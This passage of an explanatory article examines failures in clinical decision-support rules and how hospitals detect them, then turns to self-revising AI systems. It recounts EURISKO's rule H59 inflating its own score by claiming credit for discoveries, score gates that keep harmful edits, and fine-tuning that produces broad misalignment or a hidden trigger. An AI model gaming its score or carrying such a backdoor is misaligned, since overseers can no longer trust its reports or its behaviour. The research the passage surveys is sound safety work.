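| Intended | An attacker deletes "Amoxicillin is a penicillin" so that allergic patients will receive it. | A pharmacist adds "Ampicillin is a penicillin", and the system starts blocking ampicillin for allergic patients. |
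| Unintended | A tired pharmacist deletes "Amoxicillin is a penicillin" after mistaking it for a duplicate. | Someone deletes "Erythromycin is a drug" by accident. Every order still gets the same decision. |

Comparing what the old and new versions entail would flag all four edits, including the two that hurt nobody. Asking the editor what she intended would clear the ampicillin edit and expose both accidents, but an attacker would lie.

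People can also agree completely on what an edit does and disagree about whether it is harmful, as with replacing "block" with "warn" (change 6). Suppose doctors order a penicillin for 1,000 patients with a penicillin allergy on record, 50 of whom would react to it. The old rule prevents all 1,000 from receiving the drug. If doctors override 98.9% of the new rule's warnings, as they did in Birmingham, 989 patients receive it. Between 39 and 50 of them have a reaction, depending on how many of the 11 warnings that doctors heed concern patients who would react. The other 939 to 950 get the drug their doctor thought best and come to no harm.

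An allergist might call this a clear improvement, while a nurse who has seen a patient stop breathing might disagree. They may have different views on how many of the allergy labels are wrong, how severe the reactions would be, or how closely doctors read warnings, all of which better data could settle. They may also disagree about how many patients would have to receive a second-best antibiotic to outweigh one severe reaction. A reasoner can't settle that, so the hospital has to choose who makes the judgment.

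### Who relies on the rule

The same edit can do much more harm in one hospital than in another. Suppose someone deletes "Amoxicillin is a penicillin", and 100 amoxicillin orders for allergic patients get past the software. In one hospital, a pharmacist reads each chart and stops 90 of them, and a nurse who asks patients about allergies before the first dose stops eight more, so two patients receive the drug. In the other hospital, a cabinet releases whatever the software has approved, the nurses assume the computer has checked, and nearly all 100 patients receive it.

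Protections like these are weaker than they look if they share a source of information. A pharmacist and a nurse who both look for a warning on the same screen will both miss the order when the warning is absent. People also adapt to a rule. Doctors who have seen the system block penicillins for years may have stopped asking about allergies, so losing the rule could be worse than never having had it.

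A rule can become harmful even if its text and data codes stay the same. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, that tells staff when a patient's isolation precautions don't match the patient's infection. In April 2023, doctors and nurses suddenly began to override it much more often, mostly at one site, until it accounted for almost 10% of all overridden alerts. Technical staff found no error in its logic and no recent edit. Around that time, however, the clinic had replaced its universal COVID-19 mask requirement with one that applied only around high-risk patients.

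The infection-control team had wanted the alert to find patients who needed attention. The bedside nurses, many of them new, thought this kind of surveillance was not their job. The reviewers recommended a silent version that only infection-control staff would see. The alert's conclusions could stay the same, since the problem was who received them.

### Four failures in Boston

The best evidence about how rule bases fail in use comes from hospitals, because they log every alert. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (2016), Wright, Hickman and colleagues investigated four failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. They could read the software's source code and interview its developers. To estimate the size of each failure, they fitted a line to the daily alert counts from normal periods and compared it with the counts during the failure. The fitted line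 allowed for growth over time and for quiet weekends.

| Alert | Cause | How people found it | Duration | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | New drug code in another system | By chance, in a demonstration | Over three years | 9,774 alerts missing |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Accidental edit to the rule | Graphs of past alerts | 850 days | 176,708 alerts missing |
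| Reminders of all kinds | Software upgrade | Complaints from users | A few days | 859,182 extra alerts |
| Antiplatelet drugs for heart patients | Fault in an outside drug classification service | Complaints from users | 19 days | 69,592 extra alerts |

The numbers of patients are smaller, because one alert can appear several times for the same person.

Amiodarone treats irregular heartbeats and often disturbs the thyroid. The hospital's rule suggested a thyroid test for anyone who had taken the drug for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, and nobody updated the rule. The new amoxicillin code in the invented hospital (change 5) causes the same kind of failure, but in this real case the damage came on slowly. Patients already on amiodarone kept the old code in their records, so their alerts continued.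 New patients got the new code, but the rule would not have alerted for them during their first year anyway. After that, the number of alerts fell gradually as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug and others started it under the new code.

In February 2013 Wright chose this alert as an example while showing the system to colleagues, but it did not appear for several test patients who should have triggered it. Staff fixed the rule the next day. A hash of the rule would have matched throughout those three years, and a comparison of its conclusions would have found no difference. The demonstration exposed the fault because it was, in effect, a test case run on the live system with a newly entered patient.

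The discovery led the team to plot the history of all 201 active alerts, and the one for lead tests in two-year-olds stood out. It had abruptly begun to fire less often in 2009, then stopped, and resumed in 2011. Massachusetts law requires regular lead tests for children, and the alerts for children aged one, three and four had continued normally. The engineers' change log had no entry for this rule since 2006. An automatic log recorded several edits, but a software fault had scrambled their order and dates, so the team restored backup tapes from before and during the failure and compared the two versions of the rule.

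Someone had added conditions on the child's sex and on whether the child smoked, without specifying which answers should count. The software treated both conditions as false for everyone, so the rule could never apply. Wright and colleagues suspect that an engineer had meant to edit a different rule. A signed hash or a simple text comparison would have exposed the edit on the first day. Somebody removed the two conditions years later, again without recording it, and the hospital learned of the failure only after it was over.

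The two floods of unnecessary alerts were much easier to notice. In the upgrade, a programmer had tidied the code that processes reminders, expecting no effect on their behaviour. The record of a healthy two-month-old boy then filled with suggestions for mammograms, cervical smears and cholesterol tests. The antiplatelet alert was meant for heart patients not taking a drug such as aspirin. After a server restarted, the outside classification service began to report that no drug belonged to the antiplatelet class, so the system counted every heart patient as untreated. When a rule depends on something being absent, losing a classification can therefore produce more alerts rather than fewer. Users complained almost at once, but the teams needed several weeks to trace the cause.

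### How common such failures are

Wright and colleagues also surveyed a mailing list for chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of hospital software, and received 29 replies. Twenty-seven respondents had seen at least one malfunction at their own hospital, and 11 reported four or more a year. The two most common contributing factors, with 18 mentions each, were upgrades to the record system and changes to codes or data fields. Twelve respondents mentioned someone switching a rule on or off by mistake.

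Twenty-four respondents had learned of malfunctions from users, but only nine through ongoing tests and six through reports on how their alerts performed. None was totally confident that their hospital's procedures would stop every malfunction before it reached users, and 18 were not very confident or not confident at all. People who have had trouble with their software are more likely to answer such a survey, so the true share is probably lower than 27 out of 29, but the survey does show that Boston was not unusual.

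In *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (2018), Wright, Ai and colleagues gathered a larger collection of 82 cases from interviews, an online form, alert logs and the comments doctors leave when they override an alert. They had enough detail to classify 68 of these, which came from 14 sites in the United States.

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Correct design, but a mistake in building the rule | 14 |
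| Mistake in the design itself | 11 |
| New code or term that the rule did not include | 10 |
| Defect in the record software | 10 |
| Error in moving a rule between computer systems, such as from testing to live use | 7 |
| New kind of value, such as kilograms instead of pounds | 6 |
| Failure of an outside service | 4 |
| Alert text that did not match the rule | 3 |
| Rule switched on or off by mistake | 2 |
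| Edit to a component that another rule also used | 1 |

In at least 20 of the 68 cases, the trouble began outside the rule, with new codes, new values or outside services, so inspecting the rule's text would not have revealed a change. In 37 cases the rule had been wrong since it was first used, so comparing it with an earlier version could not have exposed the mistake.

Users reported 37 of the malfunctions, and reviews of alert counts revealed 17. Testing found only five, but this is weak evidence of how well testing works, because the researchers left out most faults that testers had caught before release. In 33 cases the alert appeared when it should not have, and in 18 it failed to appear when it should have. The true share of missing alerts is probably larger, since users notice unwanted alerts more readily than missing ones. At one hospital, an outside service for judging scan requests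 stopped producing alerts for four days, and nobody complained, although its alert had been appearing more than 1,000 times a day.

The collection does not classify cases by harm to patients, because too few cases included that information. The Boston study doesn't measure harm either. It counts missing alerts, and a doctor may well have ordered the thyroid test without one. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, a legal analysis of flawed clinical software, notes that some of the serious lapses linked to such systems have injured patients. But these studies don't show how many of the 68 malfunctions hurt anyone.

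### A nasal spray that counted as help with smoking

Some failures happen because a statement that was true when written becomes false as the world changes. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine malfunctions that involve how a patient takes a drug.

Varenicline tablets help people stop smoking. One organisation had an alert for smokers who were not receiving a drug to help them quit, and its list of these drugs covered every product that contained varenicline. This was sensible until 2021, when American regulators approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. Once the spray entered the drug database, its ingredient put it on the list too, and the system counted smokers who used it as already receiving help to quit. The organisation discovered the error when a researcher saw an advertisement for the spray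 on Facebook and wondered whether the list included it.

Several organisations had a similar problem with timolol, a beta-blocker that comes as eye drops for glaucoma. Their alerts recommending beta-blockers for certain heart patients did not appear for patients who used the drops, even though the drops are no substitute for a tablet. In another case, a list of blood-pressure drugs included minoxidil, which people also rub on their scalps to regrow hair. A tool that used the list to recruit older adults on several blood-pressure drugs for a study also selected people who took only one such drug and used minoxidil for hair loss. Selecting the wrong person for a study wastes a phone call, but the same entry could do more damage in a rule about doses.

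Three of the nine faults were found through comments that doctors typed when they overrode an alert, such as "cyclosporine is eye drops!" All three alerts had appeared when they should not have. In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues read such comments systematically to find faults. This method can't find a fault that keeps an alert from ever appearing, because doctors then have no alert to comment on.

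Wright and colleagues advise developers to consider, for each drug in a rule, whether the rule should apply only to certain routes, even if the drug currently has only one. They also suggest having a program notify engineers whenever an existing drug becomes available by a new route, which would have flagged the nasal spray. Such a program monitors the vocabulary for changes rather than the rules.

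### Preventing malfunctions

After the Boston failures, the investigators recommended that hospitals retest all their rules after any edit to a rule and after major upgrades. They also wanted someone other than the person who made the edit to do the testing, and tools that show which rules depend on a code before anyone changes it. Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, agree that an edited rule needs testing but doubt that a hospital can retest everything whenever another part of the record system changes, because such changes are too frequent.

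Wright, Ash and colleagues (2018), in *Best practices for preventing malfunctions in rule-based clinical decision support alerts*, later asked experts to choose between such measures. They used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers questions in rounds and sees the group's answers in between. They started with 72 practices from the literature, interviews and earlier research. In the first round, 28 experts reduced these to 47, ranging from design and testing to monitoring and staffing. In the second, 25 experts rated the importance and feasibility of each. Wright and colleagues concluded that not every organisation has the resources and staff to adopt all 47, and that the most robust processes require a data warehouse, a central store of records from many systems. The ratings are informed opinion, and the study did not measure how many malfunctions any of the practices prevents.

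The Mayo Clinic's screening method takes less work because it uses reports that its record software already provides. From January to June 2023, the clinic's hospitals logged about 51 million alert events, most of them invisible to staff. About 1,500 different alerts interrupted staff, and 11 of these accounted for nearly half of all overrides, so a panel of more than 30 specialists could discuss the most overridden alerts in a single meeting. Eight of the 11 had stayed at a steady level throughout, and three had risen sharply. The most frequent one prompted doctors to verify which medicines a patient took at home. Staff dismissed it 99% of the time, partly because it appeared if a doctor opened the medicine list before the pharmacist had finished with it.

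*A Systematic Approach* treats frequent overrides as a sign of malfunction. The method ranks alerts by how often people dismiss them, so an alert that has stopped firing drops off the list. Monthly screening by this method would have missed the amiodarone failure for three years.

### Counting how often a rule fires

A rule fires when its conditions hold and it produces an alert or a block. To catch silent failures, a hospital can record how often each rule fires and investigate when the count changes, but it is difficult to decide which changes are more than chance.

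If a rule fires at a steady average rate and its firings are independent, the weekly counts follow a Poisson distribution. Its variance equals its mean, so the standard deviation is the square root of the mean. For an alert that averages 40 a week, this is √40, or about 6.3. A week with 22 alerts is 18 below average, or nearly three standard deviations. A count that low would occur by chance in about one week in 700, so somebody should find out what happened.

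However, a hospital that watches 200 such alerts makes 200 of these comparisons every week and should expect about 15 chance alarms a year from low counts alone. England's system for monitoring hospital deaths has the same problem. According to *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, the system followed 122 groups of diagnoses and procedures at 135 hospital trusts, with a one in 1,000 chance of a false alarm per group, trust and year. Over three years, this could produce 49 false alarms, or 19% of the 255 alarms the system raised.

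Real counts also vary for reasons the Poisson model ignores, such as clinics closing at weekends and flu vaccinations coming in autumn. In *Change-Point Detection Method for Clinical Decision Support System Rule Monitoring*, Liu, Wright and Hauskrecht first remove the weekly pattern. Their program then tests whether two averages, one before some day and one after it, explain the last 14 days of counts much better than a single average does. It uses a distribution that tolerates an occasional extreme day.

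They tested the program on 22 known changes in 14 rules. At almost any given false-alarm rate, it detected the changes sooner than the older methods they tried. They also artificially altered the counts of four other rules. The program did well when these counts doubled or halved, but only slightly better than random scoring when they rose by a fifth or fell by a sixth.

A slow decline can escape this comparison. Suppose an alert that averages 40 firings a week loses one each week, so that after 18 weeks it averages 22. The difference between two consecutive weeks varies by chance with a standard deviation of seven to nine, which hides a drop of one. If the hospital keeps recalculating its baseline from recent weeks, the baseline falls with the counts.

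One remedy is to keep the original average as the standard and add up the shortfalls. This is a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. If xₜ is the count in week t, the hospital could compute

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + 40 − xₜ − 3)

starting from zero, and raise an alarm when the total passes 30. The 3 is an allowance for small variations, and the maximum prevents a few busy weeks from building up credit. Leaving random variation aside, the total passes 30 in week 11 of the decline, when the alert still fires 29 times a week. A count of 29 would not look alarming by itself. *Detecting change in comparison to peers in NHS prescribing data*, which adapts the method to family doctors' prescriptions in England, gives the same reason for preferring it to standard control charts: it can detect small changes that build up over time. The fixed average has its own weakness, since a growing hospital produces more alerts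 every year, and that growth can cancel out a failure.

Whether a hospital detects a failed alert can depend on which statistical model it uses. In *Using statistical anomaly detection models to find clinical decision support malfunctions*, Ray, McEvoy and colleagues (2018) tried six models on four alerts with known failures. Five models, including one based on the Poisson distribution, detected the failures in the alert for lead tests and in one for pneumococcal vaccination. For the amiodarone alert, they reported success only with the sixth model, E-Divisive with Median. A hospital using one of the other five might have missed the amiodarone failure, which is the one that most resembles a new drug code.

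### Monitoring at a hospital in Oregon

Kassakian and colleagues applied simple control charts to five years of data from Oregon Health and Science University. First, one of them looked at the history of each of 226 alerts and picked out 21 that seemed abnormal. Investigation confirmed four malfunctions, none of which users or analysts had noticed before. Eight others had innocent explanations, and nine remained unexplained, partly because the software overwrote the old version of a rule whenever someone edited it.

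One alert, which directed doctors to a set of standard orders for enoxaparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, was linked to a dummy entry in the drug list. During routine maintenance someone added the real entry. Doctors began to choose that instead, and the alert went from firing 60 to 100 times a month to fewer than ten. A flu vaccination alert stayed off for two winters because the analyst who normally switched it on was on leave both times. An alert about missing height measurements, which doctors need for calculating chemotherapy doses, stopped when the clinic it was tied to no longer existed in the scheduling system.

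In the fourth malfunction, someone lengthened the list of drugs that would suppress an alert for heart patients. The number of alerts at least doubled the same day, and nobody could explain why. An analyst who had read only the edited rule would have predicted fewer alerts.

The researchers then ran four standard tests on the 154 alerts with a stable enough history. The tests looked for a single extreme value, two out of three values that were fairly extreme on the same side, eight in a row on one side of the average, and six in a row that steadily rose or fell. They flagged 62 alerts, including 18 of the 19 (95%) that the human reviewer had picked out, so only 29% of the flags agreed with the reviewer. The test for a steady rise or fall contributed nothing to those 18, which is understandable because random variation will usually interrupt a slow decline before it produces six falls in a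 row.

The 29% also overstates how often a flag led to a real fault, because a flag was counted as right if the reviewer thought the graph looked odd, and many odd graphs had innocent explanations. Only three of the 62 flags correspond to confirmed malfunctions, although the researchers did not investigate the 44 that the reviewer had judged normal.

In the invented hospital, suppose the system normally blocks 40 orders a week.

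| Change | Blocked orders per week | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Lines reordered | About 40 | None |
| 2. "Amoxicillin is a food" added | None, because the reasoner reports a contradiction | Delays until someone repairs the axioms |
| 3. "Every drug is a penicillin" added | Far more than 40 | Patients with a penicillin allergy go without drugs |
| 4. "Amoxicillin is a penicillin" deleted | None | Allergic patients receive amoxicillin |
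| 5. New code for amoxicillin | None | Allergic patients receive amoxicillin |
| 6. "Block" replaced with "warn" | None, but about 40 warnings | Disputed |

Counting blocks reveals the new amoxicillin code without anyone having to think of codes in advance. But it works only after the change has gone live, so some patients may receive the drug before the alarm. The drop would also be much harder to see in a hospital with many penicillins, where losing the blocks for one of them might reduce the count by only a few a week.

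### When most edits are harmless

Even a good check gives mostly false alarms if harmful edits are rare. Suppose a hospital makes 1,000 edits to its rules, and ten of them are harmful. A check that flags 90% of harmful edits and 10% of harmless ones would flag nine harmful edits and 99 harmless ones.

- It flags 9 of the 10 harmful edits.
- It also flags 99 of the 990 harmless ones.

The reviewer therefore gets 108 flags, of which 9 are right, or about 8%. In general, if h is the share of edits that are harmful, c the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

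hc / (hc + (1 − h)f)

Improving the catch rate hardly helps, because a check that caught all ten harmful edits would still raise 99 false alarms, and only 9% of its flags would be right. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% helps much more, since the reviewer would then get about 19 flags, nearly half of them right. Few checks come close to a 1% false-alarm rate. The curated protein ontology that Orzechowski and colleagues tested wrongly flagged about one in six correct answers.

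The base rate is even lower in continuous monitoring. The Oregon hospital had four confirmed malfunctions in 8,300 alert-months (an alert-month is one alert in use for one month). A monthly check for new malfunctions, with the same 90% detection rate and 10% false-alarm rate, would have raised about 830 false alarms to find three or four of them.

Running a second check on the flagged edits can reduce the load. If it has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently, it reduces the 108 flags to about 18, of which 8 are right, but lets about two harmful edits through instead of one. The assumption of independence is the weak point, because two checks that rely on the same list of drugs will tend to raise the same false alarms and miss the same errors.

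Reviewing flags may be worthwhile even when few of them are correct. If each flag takes ten minutes to review, 108 flags take 18 hours, or two hours for each harmful edit stopped. That time is well spent if one of those edits would have let amoxicillin reach allergic patients. But this estimate holds only if the reviewer reads the last flag as carefully as the first, even after finding that eleven out of twelve are false. If she dismisses half the flags unread, the effective catch rate falls from 90% to 45%.

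People will put up with more false alarms when more is at stake. In interviews for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, one clinician in Boston said that "for things that are more serious, having false positives is tolerable." The invented hospital could likewise have a pharmacist review every edit that stops the system from blocking a drug, even if most turn out to be harmless, and check only a sample of the edits to its list of bandages.

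## Learned rules: when the system revises its own rules or holds them in its weights

A pharmacist can review edits to the invented hospital's five lines because her colleagues make them and the lines are short. Some AI systems rewrite their own rules, often faster than anyone can read them. Others have no written rules because training stored what they learned in the weights of a neural network.

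### EURISKO and rule H59

Douglas Lenat conceived EURISKO, a program for discovering new rules of thumb, in 1976 and developed it at Stanford. Each rule had a record with its creator, its creation date and a score of up to 1,000 for how useful it had been (Lenat 1983, *EURISKO*). The program treated rules like any other concept, so one rule could examine and rewrite another.

EURISKO's best-known success came in a war game in which players spend a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships, under more than 100 pages of rules. It simulated battles, compared the winning and losing fleets, and turned the differences into design rules. Its fleets won the national tournament in 1981 and again in 1982, after the organisers had changed the rules. Many of its discoveries were loopholes. In the game, a hit on a ship's crew reduces it to the next lower power of ten, for example from 370 to 100. EURISKO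 designed ships that needed 99 crew members and put 101 aboard, so the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship. Lenat concedes that little of this would apply to real navies.

One of the first rules that EURISKO wrote, H59, soon had a score of 999. Lenat couldn't see why, so he monitored it closely and found that whenever the program produced a promising conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. This kind of behavior was difficult to prevent because the rules could rewrite any part of the program, including any safeguard. Lenat eventually moved a small part of the code to a level that the rules could not modify.

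Another new rule was to delete all rules written by EURISKO, on the grounds that they were terrible. This rule applied to itself, and luckily it was among the first the program deleted. Lenat had also wanted EURISKO to improve its control code, which decides what to work on next, but its edits to that code always caused bugs.

Lenat did much of the checking by hand. Designing the fleets took 1,300 hours of computing. About every 12 hours, usually after an overnight run, he went through the results, deleted rules he considered wrong, and rewarded those he understood and liked. That comes to roughly 100 reviews. He credits 60% of the tournament win to himself and 40% to the program.

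H59 would probably have passed most of the checks described so far. It contradicted nothing, and a comparison of two versions would have listed it as one new rule among many. A stated requirement could have exposed it, such as one that let a rule name itself as a discoverer only if it had taken part in the discovery. But somebody would have had to foresee the trick, and the requirement would have needed protection from the rules it applied to. Lenat's protected code served the same purpose as a separately signed list of penicillin codes at the hospital.

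### How newer systems accept an edit

Language models can now revise the ontologies they work with. A typical system attempts a set of tasks, looks for failures that a better ontology might have prevented, and drafts an edit. Systems differ most in how they decide whether to keep the edit.

*Evo-DKD* (Raman, Aravindh R and Ragav, 2026) uses a language model to draft each new fact along with a written justification. The program rejects facts that break the ontology's schema or duplicate existing ones. A language model, which can be the same one, then checks whether the justification supports the fact. If the model answers yes, the program adds the fact to the ontology.

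In their example, a user writes that Ozempic helps manage weight loss in diabetic patients, and the system stores the fact "Ozempic manages weight". The justification mentions diabetes but the stored fact does not, so a program that reads only the facts could apply this one to patients without diabetes.

On synthetic test examples, the model's facts matched the reference exactly 93% of the time. This figure measures how well the model turns a sentence into a fact, not how many false facts the checks would stop. One of the scores for justification quality came from a small classifier trained on film reviews. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that a model checking its own work is not fully independent, and call the evaluation a controlled simulation study.

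*SkillDAG* (2026) presents an agent that revises a graph of its own skills while it works. It too relies on the agent's judgment, and adds three checks that are "structural rather than semantic by design". One check requires a history log so that someone can undo a bad edit.

Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoOntology*, let test results decide. Their system helps an agent answer questions about a company's data. It studies records of the agent's earlier work, attributes a recurring failure to some part of the ontology, and drafts an edit to that part. Then it runs the same agent on the same validation tasks with the old ontology L and the edited one L′, and keeps the edit only if

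score(L′) − score(L) ≥ τ

where τ is a margin set in advance. The final test uses other tasks, and by then the ontology can no longer change.

This gate improved scores in one test, in which agents researched companies' annual reports. Chong and colleagues averaged the results over four language models. The agents scored 69.5% without an ontology, 81.8% with the first version of the ontology, and 89.5% with the revised version. When the system accepted every edit it drafted, the score was 78.3%, so unchecked revision was worse than keeping the first version.

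*Procedural Graphs* (2026) uses a looser test for edits to the graph that guides its agent. It keeps any edit that does not lower the validation score, so an edit that has no effect on the validation tasks passes. In *SecureGARD* (2026), a language model proposes axioms from summaries of training runs, and validation results can be used only to reject a proposal, not to support or strengthen it. The system then freezes the accepted ontology before deployment.

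### What a better score shows

Suppose the invented hospital lets a language model revise its ontology and keeps any edit that raises the share of past orders that go through without a complaint from the doctor. The system blocks 40 of 1,000 orders, and the doctor complains each time, so the score is 96%. Deleting "Amoxicillin is a penicillin" (change 4) raises the score to 100%, so the hospital keeps the edit. If the model later proposes restoring the line, the score falls back to 96%, and the hospital rejects the repair.

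A better score would be the share of orders on which the system agrees with a pharmacist. The deletion would then lower the score by four points and be rejected. But the sample, like any set of test cases, might not include an order affected by the false addition "Azithromycin is a penicillin". The score would then stay the same, and the gate in *Procedural Graphs* would accept the edit. The gate in *EvoOntology* would reject it on its own, but could accept it as part of a larger edit that improved other answers.

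Chong and colleagues' results show that a task score can be only loosely tied to what an ontology means. When they classified the accepted edits by the part of the system changed, edits to the tools agents use to look things up accounted for 57% of the improvement, although such edits need not change what the ontology says. Constraints govern the valid use of the ontology's terms. In a database of playing cards, for example, one constraint states that whether a card is banned depends on the game format. Removing all constraints from the finished ontology lowered the score by only 3.5 points, so the loss of a single one could easily go unnoticed.

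The same starting ontology also developed differently for each language model. When a model used an ontology revised for a different model, the score was at least 5.7 points lower than with the ontology revised for it. All the versions could still be accurate, since different models may need help with different things. But the score evidently measures how useful an ontology is to one model, and an ontology can become more useful while becoming less accurate.

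Edits can pass the gate and still reduce performance on new tasks. The final score was 3.6 points below the first version's when Chong and colleagues allowed changes only to the ontology's contents, and 8.7 points below when they allowed changes only to its schema. They apparently kept the gate in these runs. If so, edits that had improved the validation score did not help on the final test, perhaps because the validation set was too small to distinguish real improvements from luck.

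Since the revised ontology is still written down, all the earlier checks still apply. A reasoner can look for contradictions, as HermiT did with the schema drafts, and other programs can compare entailments or try to prove requirements. People can also read the edits. The *EvoOntology* runs produced only 20 accepted rounds of edits across the four models, which a person could review in a day or two. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends that language models propose and explain changes, while reasoners, regression tests and people decide whether to accept them. The explanations may be the weak point. *Towards Trustworthy AI Agents through Ontologies, Knowledge Graphs and Agent Memory Management* says the field still lacks methods for explaining to an ontology's owners the changes made automatically, as well as agreed measures of an ontology's quality.

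Which checks are practical also depends on when the ontology changes. An owner can test and sign a frozen ontology once. If the system edits the ontology while in use, the system would have to sign its own edits, and those signatures would prove only that the system had made the edits.

### Instructions that grow with every update

Many agents follow a long set of instructions in plain English instead of a formal ontology, and some revise these instructions after each batch of work. *Scoped Verification for Reliable Long-Horizon Agentic Context Evolution under Distribution Shift* (Hsu and Lu, 2026) compares ten earlier systems that revise their own instructions, notes or memories. By Hsu and Lu's reading, the papers on six of these systems describe no explicit check on the revised text itself. Two of the six keep a revision if the agent's score improves.

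Hsu and Lu then tested three ways of updating the instructions of a customer service agent for a telephone company. In the simplest, a language model edited the text directly and was told to avoid conflicts and duplicates. The second split the instructions into a graph of small units, such as rules and facts, with links for support, exceptions and order. The third, called GRACE, used the same graph, but the model also searched the neighbourhood of each edit for contradictions and redundant units, and repaired them.

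Each method made ten updates, and Hsu and Lu ran the whole process five times. The table shows the average share of 66 test tasks that the agent completed in all three attempts.

| Method | Start | After 6 updates | After 8 | After 10 | Final length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 9.1% | 21.5% | 23.6% | 19.1% | 82,592 |
| Graph without checks | 9.1% | 45.8% | 30.3% | 24.8% | 54,893 |
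| Graph with checks (GRACE) | 9.1% | 53.0% | 59.4% | 66.1% | 51,413 |

After six updates, the difference between the two graph methods could have been due to chance. Over the next four, the unchecked graph lost more than half of its gain, and an owner who had stopped testing after the sixth would have missed the decline. A self-revising system therefore needs new tests after every update, even if the last several went well.

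Contradictions do not explain this decline. A language model that audited one run of each method found an average of 3.35 contradictions in the plain text but fewer than two in either graph. The unchecked graph did contain more redundant units, and Hsu and Lu conclude that a system must merge overlapping instructions as well as avoid contradictions. The evidence for this explanation is modest, since it comes from single runs and GRACE also made about twice as many language-model calls per update as the unchecked graph did. But the decline itself appeared in the averages of five runs.

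### Rules extracted from a trained network

Suppose the hospital replaces its rules with a neural network trained on past decisions. A reasoner can't work with the network's weights, but an engineer can try to write rules that imitate the network. Trepan, a program that Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published in 1996, runs many examples through a network and builds a decision tree that reproduces its answers. The hospital could then check the tree like any other rule base.

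How much those checks reveal about the network depends on the tree's fidelity, the share of inputs on which the extracted rules and the network give the same answer:

fidelity = inputs with the same answer / all inputs

Fidelity is different from accuracy. If the network allows amoxicillin for an allergic patient, faithful rules must allow it too.

Suppose the extracted rules agree with the network on 990,000 of a million orders, a fidelity of 99%, and a solver proves that the rules block every penicillin order for an allergic patient. The network also blocks these orders wherever it agrees with the rules, but the proof does not cover its decisions on the 10,000 orders where they disagree.

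Those 10,000 may include the orders that matter most. If the million orders include 5,000 that prescribe penicillins to allergic patients, the network could let all 5,000 through and still agree with the rules 99% of the time. The hospital should measure fidelity separately on dangerous orders. It should also repeat the measurement when its patients or drugs change, because 99% fidelity on last year's orders is weak evidence of fidelity on different ones.

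Extracted rules are also an unreliable way to compare two versions of a network. Suppose an engineer extracts rules from the old and new networks, each with 99% fidelity on the same million orders, and gets identical rules. Each network can still differ from the rules on 10,000 orders, so the two networks can disagree with each other on as many as 20,000. Running both networks on the million orders gives the exact number of disagreements without extracting any rules.

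The hospital can avoid the gap by using the extracted rules instead of the network, but it would lose whatever the network did better. Or it can run both and send every disagreement to a pharmacist, who would review 10,000 of the million orders. Every order decided automatically would then meet the proved requirement.

Large language models are much harder to summarise in this way, because they answer almost any question in free text. Researchers have extracted some of the information stored in them. In *Evontree*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2025) prompted a model with eight billion parameters to list subclasses and synonyms for medical and biological terms such as "antibiotic" and "cell". They kept the statements that the model confirmed as true under several differently worded prompts.

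Next, Tu and colleagues looked for statements that supported one another. For example, if muscle fibre is a synonym of muscle cell and every muscle cell is a cell, then every muscle fibre should be a cell. If the model had confirmed all three statements, they considered the two about subclasses reliable. Two other language models judged whether the statements were correct.

| Subclass statements | Number | Judged correct |
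|---|---|---|
| First draft | 58,309 | 47.8% |
| Confirmed by the model | 24,276 | 72.6% |
| Also supported by a synonym | 14,169 | 74.8% |

The logical check raised accuracy by only about two percentage points, and roughly 3,600 of the surviving statements were still judged incorrect. Tu and colleagues argue that three false statements are very unlikely to support one another, but all the statements came from one model, which may make related mistakes. If it treats erythromycin as a synonym of amoxicillin, for example, it will probably also call erythromycin a penicillin, and the two errors will support each other.

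These percentages measure whether the statements are true, not whether the model acts on them. A model can confirm that amoxicillin is a penicillin when asked and still recommend it to a patient with a penicillin allergy. To measure fidelity, the hospital would have to compare the extracted statements with the model's recommendations.

### When narrow training changes conduct broadly

Developers usually change a language model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. A signature check can show that the weights have changed but not how the change affects the model's behavior, and there are no axioms to check for contradictions. The most direct remaining method is to give the old and new models the same prompts and compare their answers.

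The choice of prompts matters because fine-tuning can change a model's behavior on subjects unrelated to the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws without mentioning them. The new model wrote insecure code, but it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, for instance that AI should enslave humans. It gave harmful answers to a selected set of these questions about 20% of the time, while the original model never did.

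The context of the code in the examples seems to matter as well as the code itself. In a control experiment, the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class, and training on the same kind of code did not have the broad effect. In another experiment, the examples contained insecure code only when a specific marker appeared in the prompt. That model gave harmful answers when the marker was present but rarely otherwise, so a tester who didn't know the marker would have found little wrong.

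Training data other than code can have the same effect. In 2025, Edward Turner and colleagues produced similar models by training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of extreme sports. That year, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI connected the effect to internal features that resemble a persona. On this account, training on bad advice about one subject strengthens a general pattern of bad character, which affects the model's answers on other subjects.

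A reviewer can trace which conclusions depend on an edited line in a written rule base, but not which of a model's answers depend on a change made by fine-tuning. If the hospital fine-tunes a model on its prescribing records, it should therefore also test how the model handles privacy, honesty and other subjects that the records don't cover. The 3/n rule for random samples applies here too, so finding a rare effect can take thousands of prompts.

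### Training that improves the test

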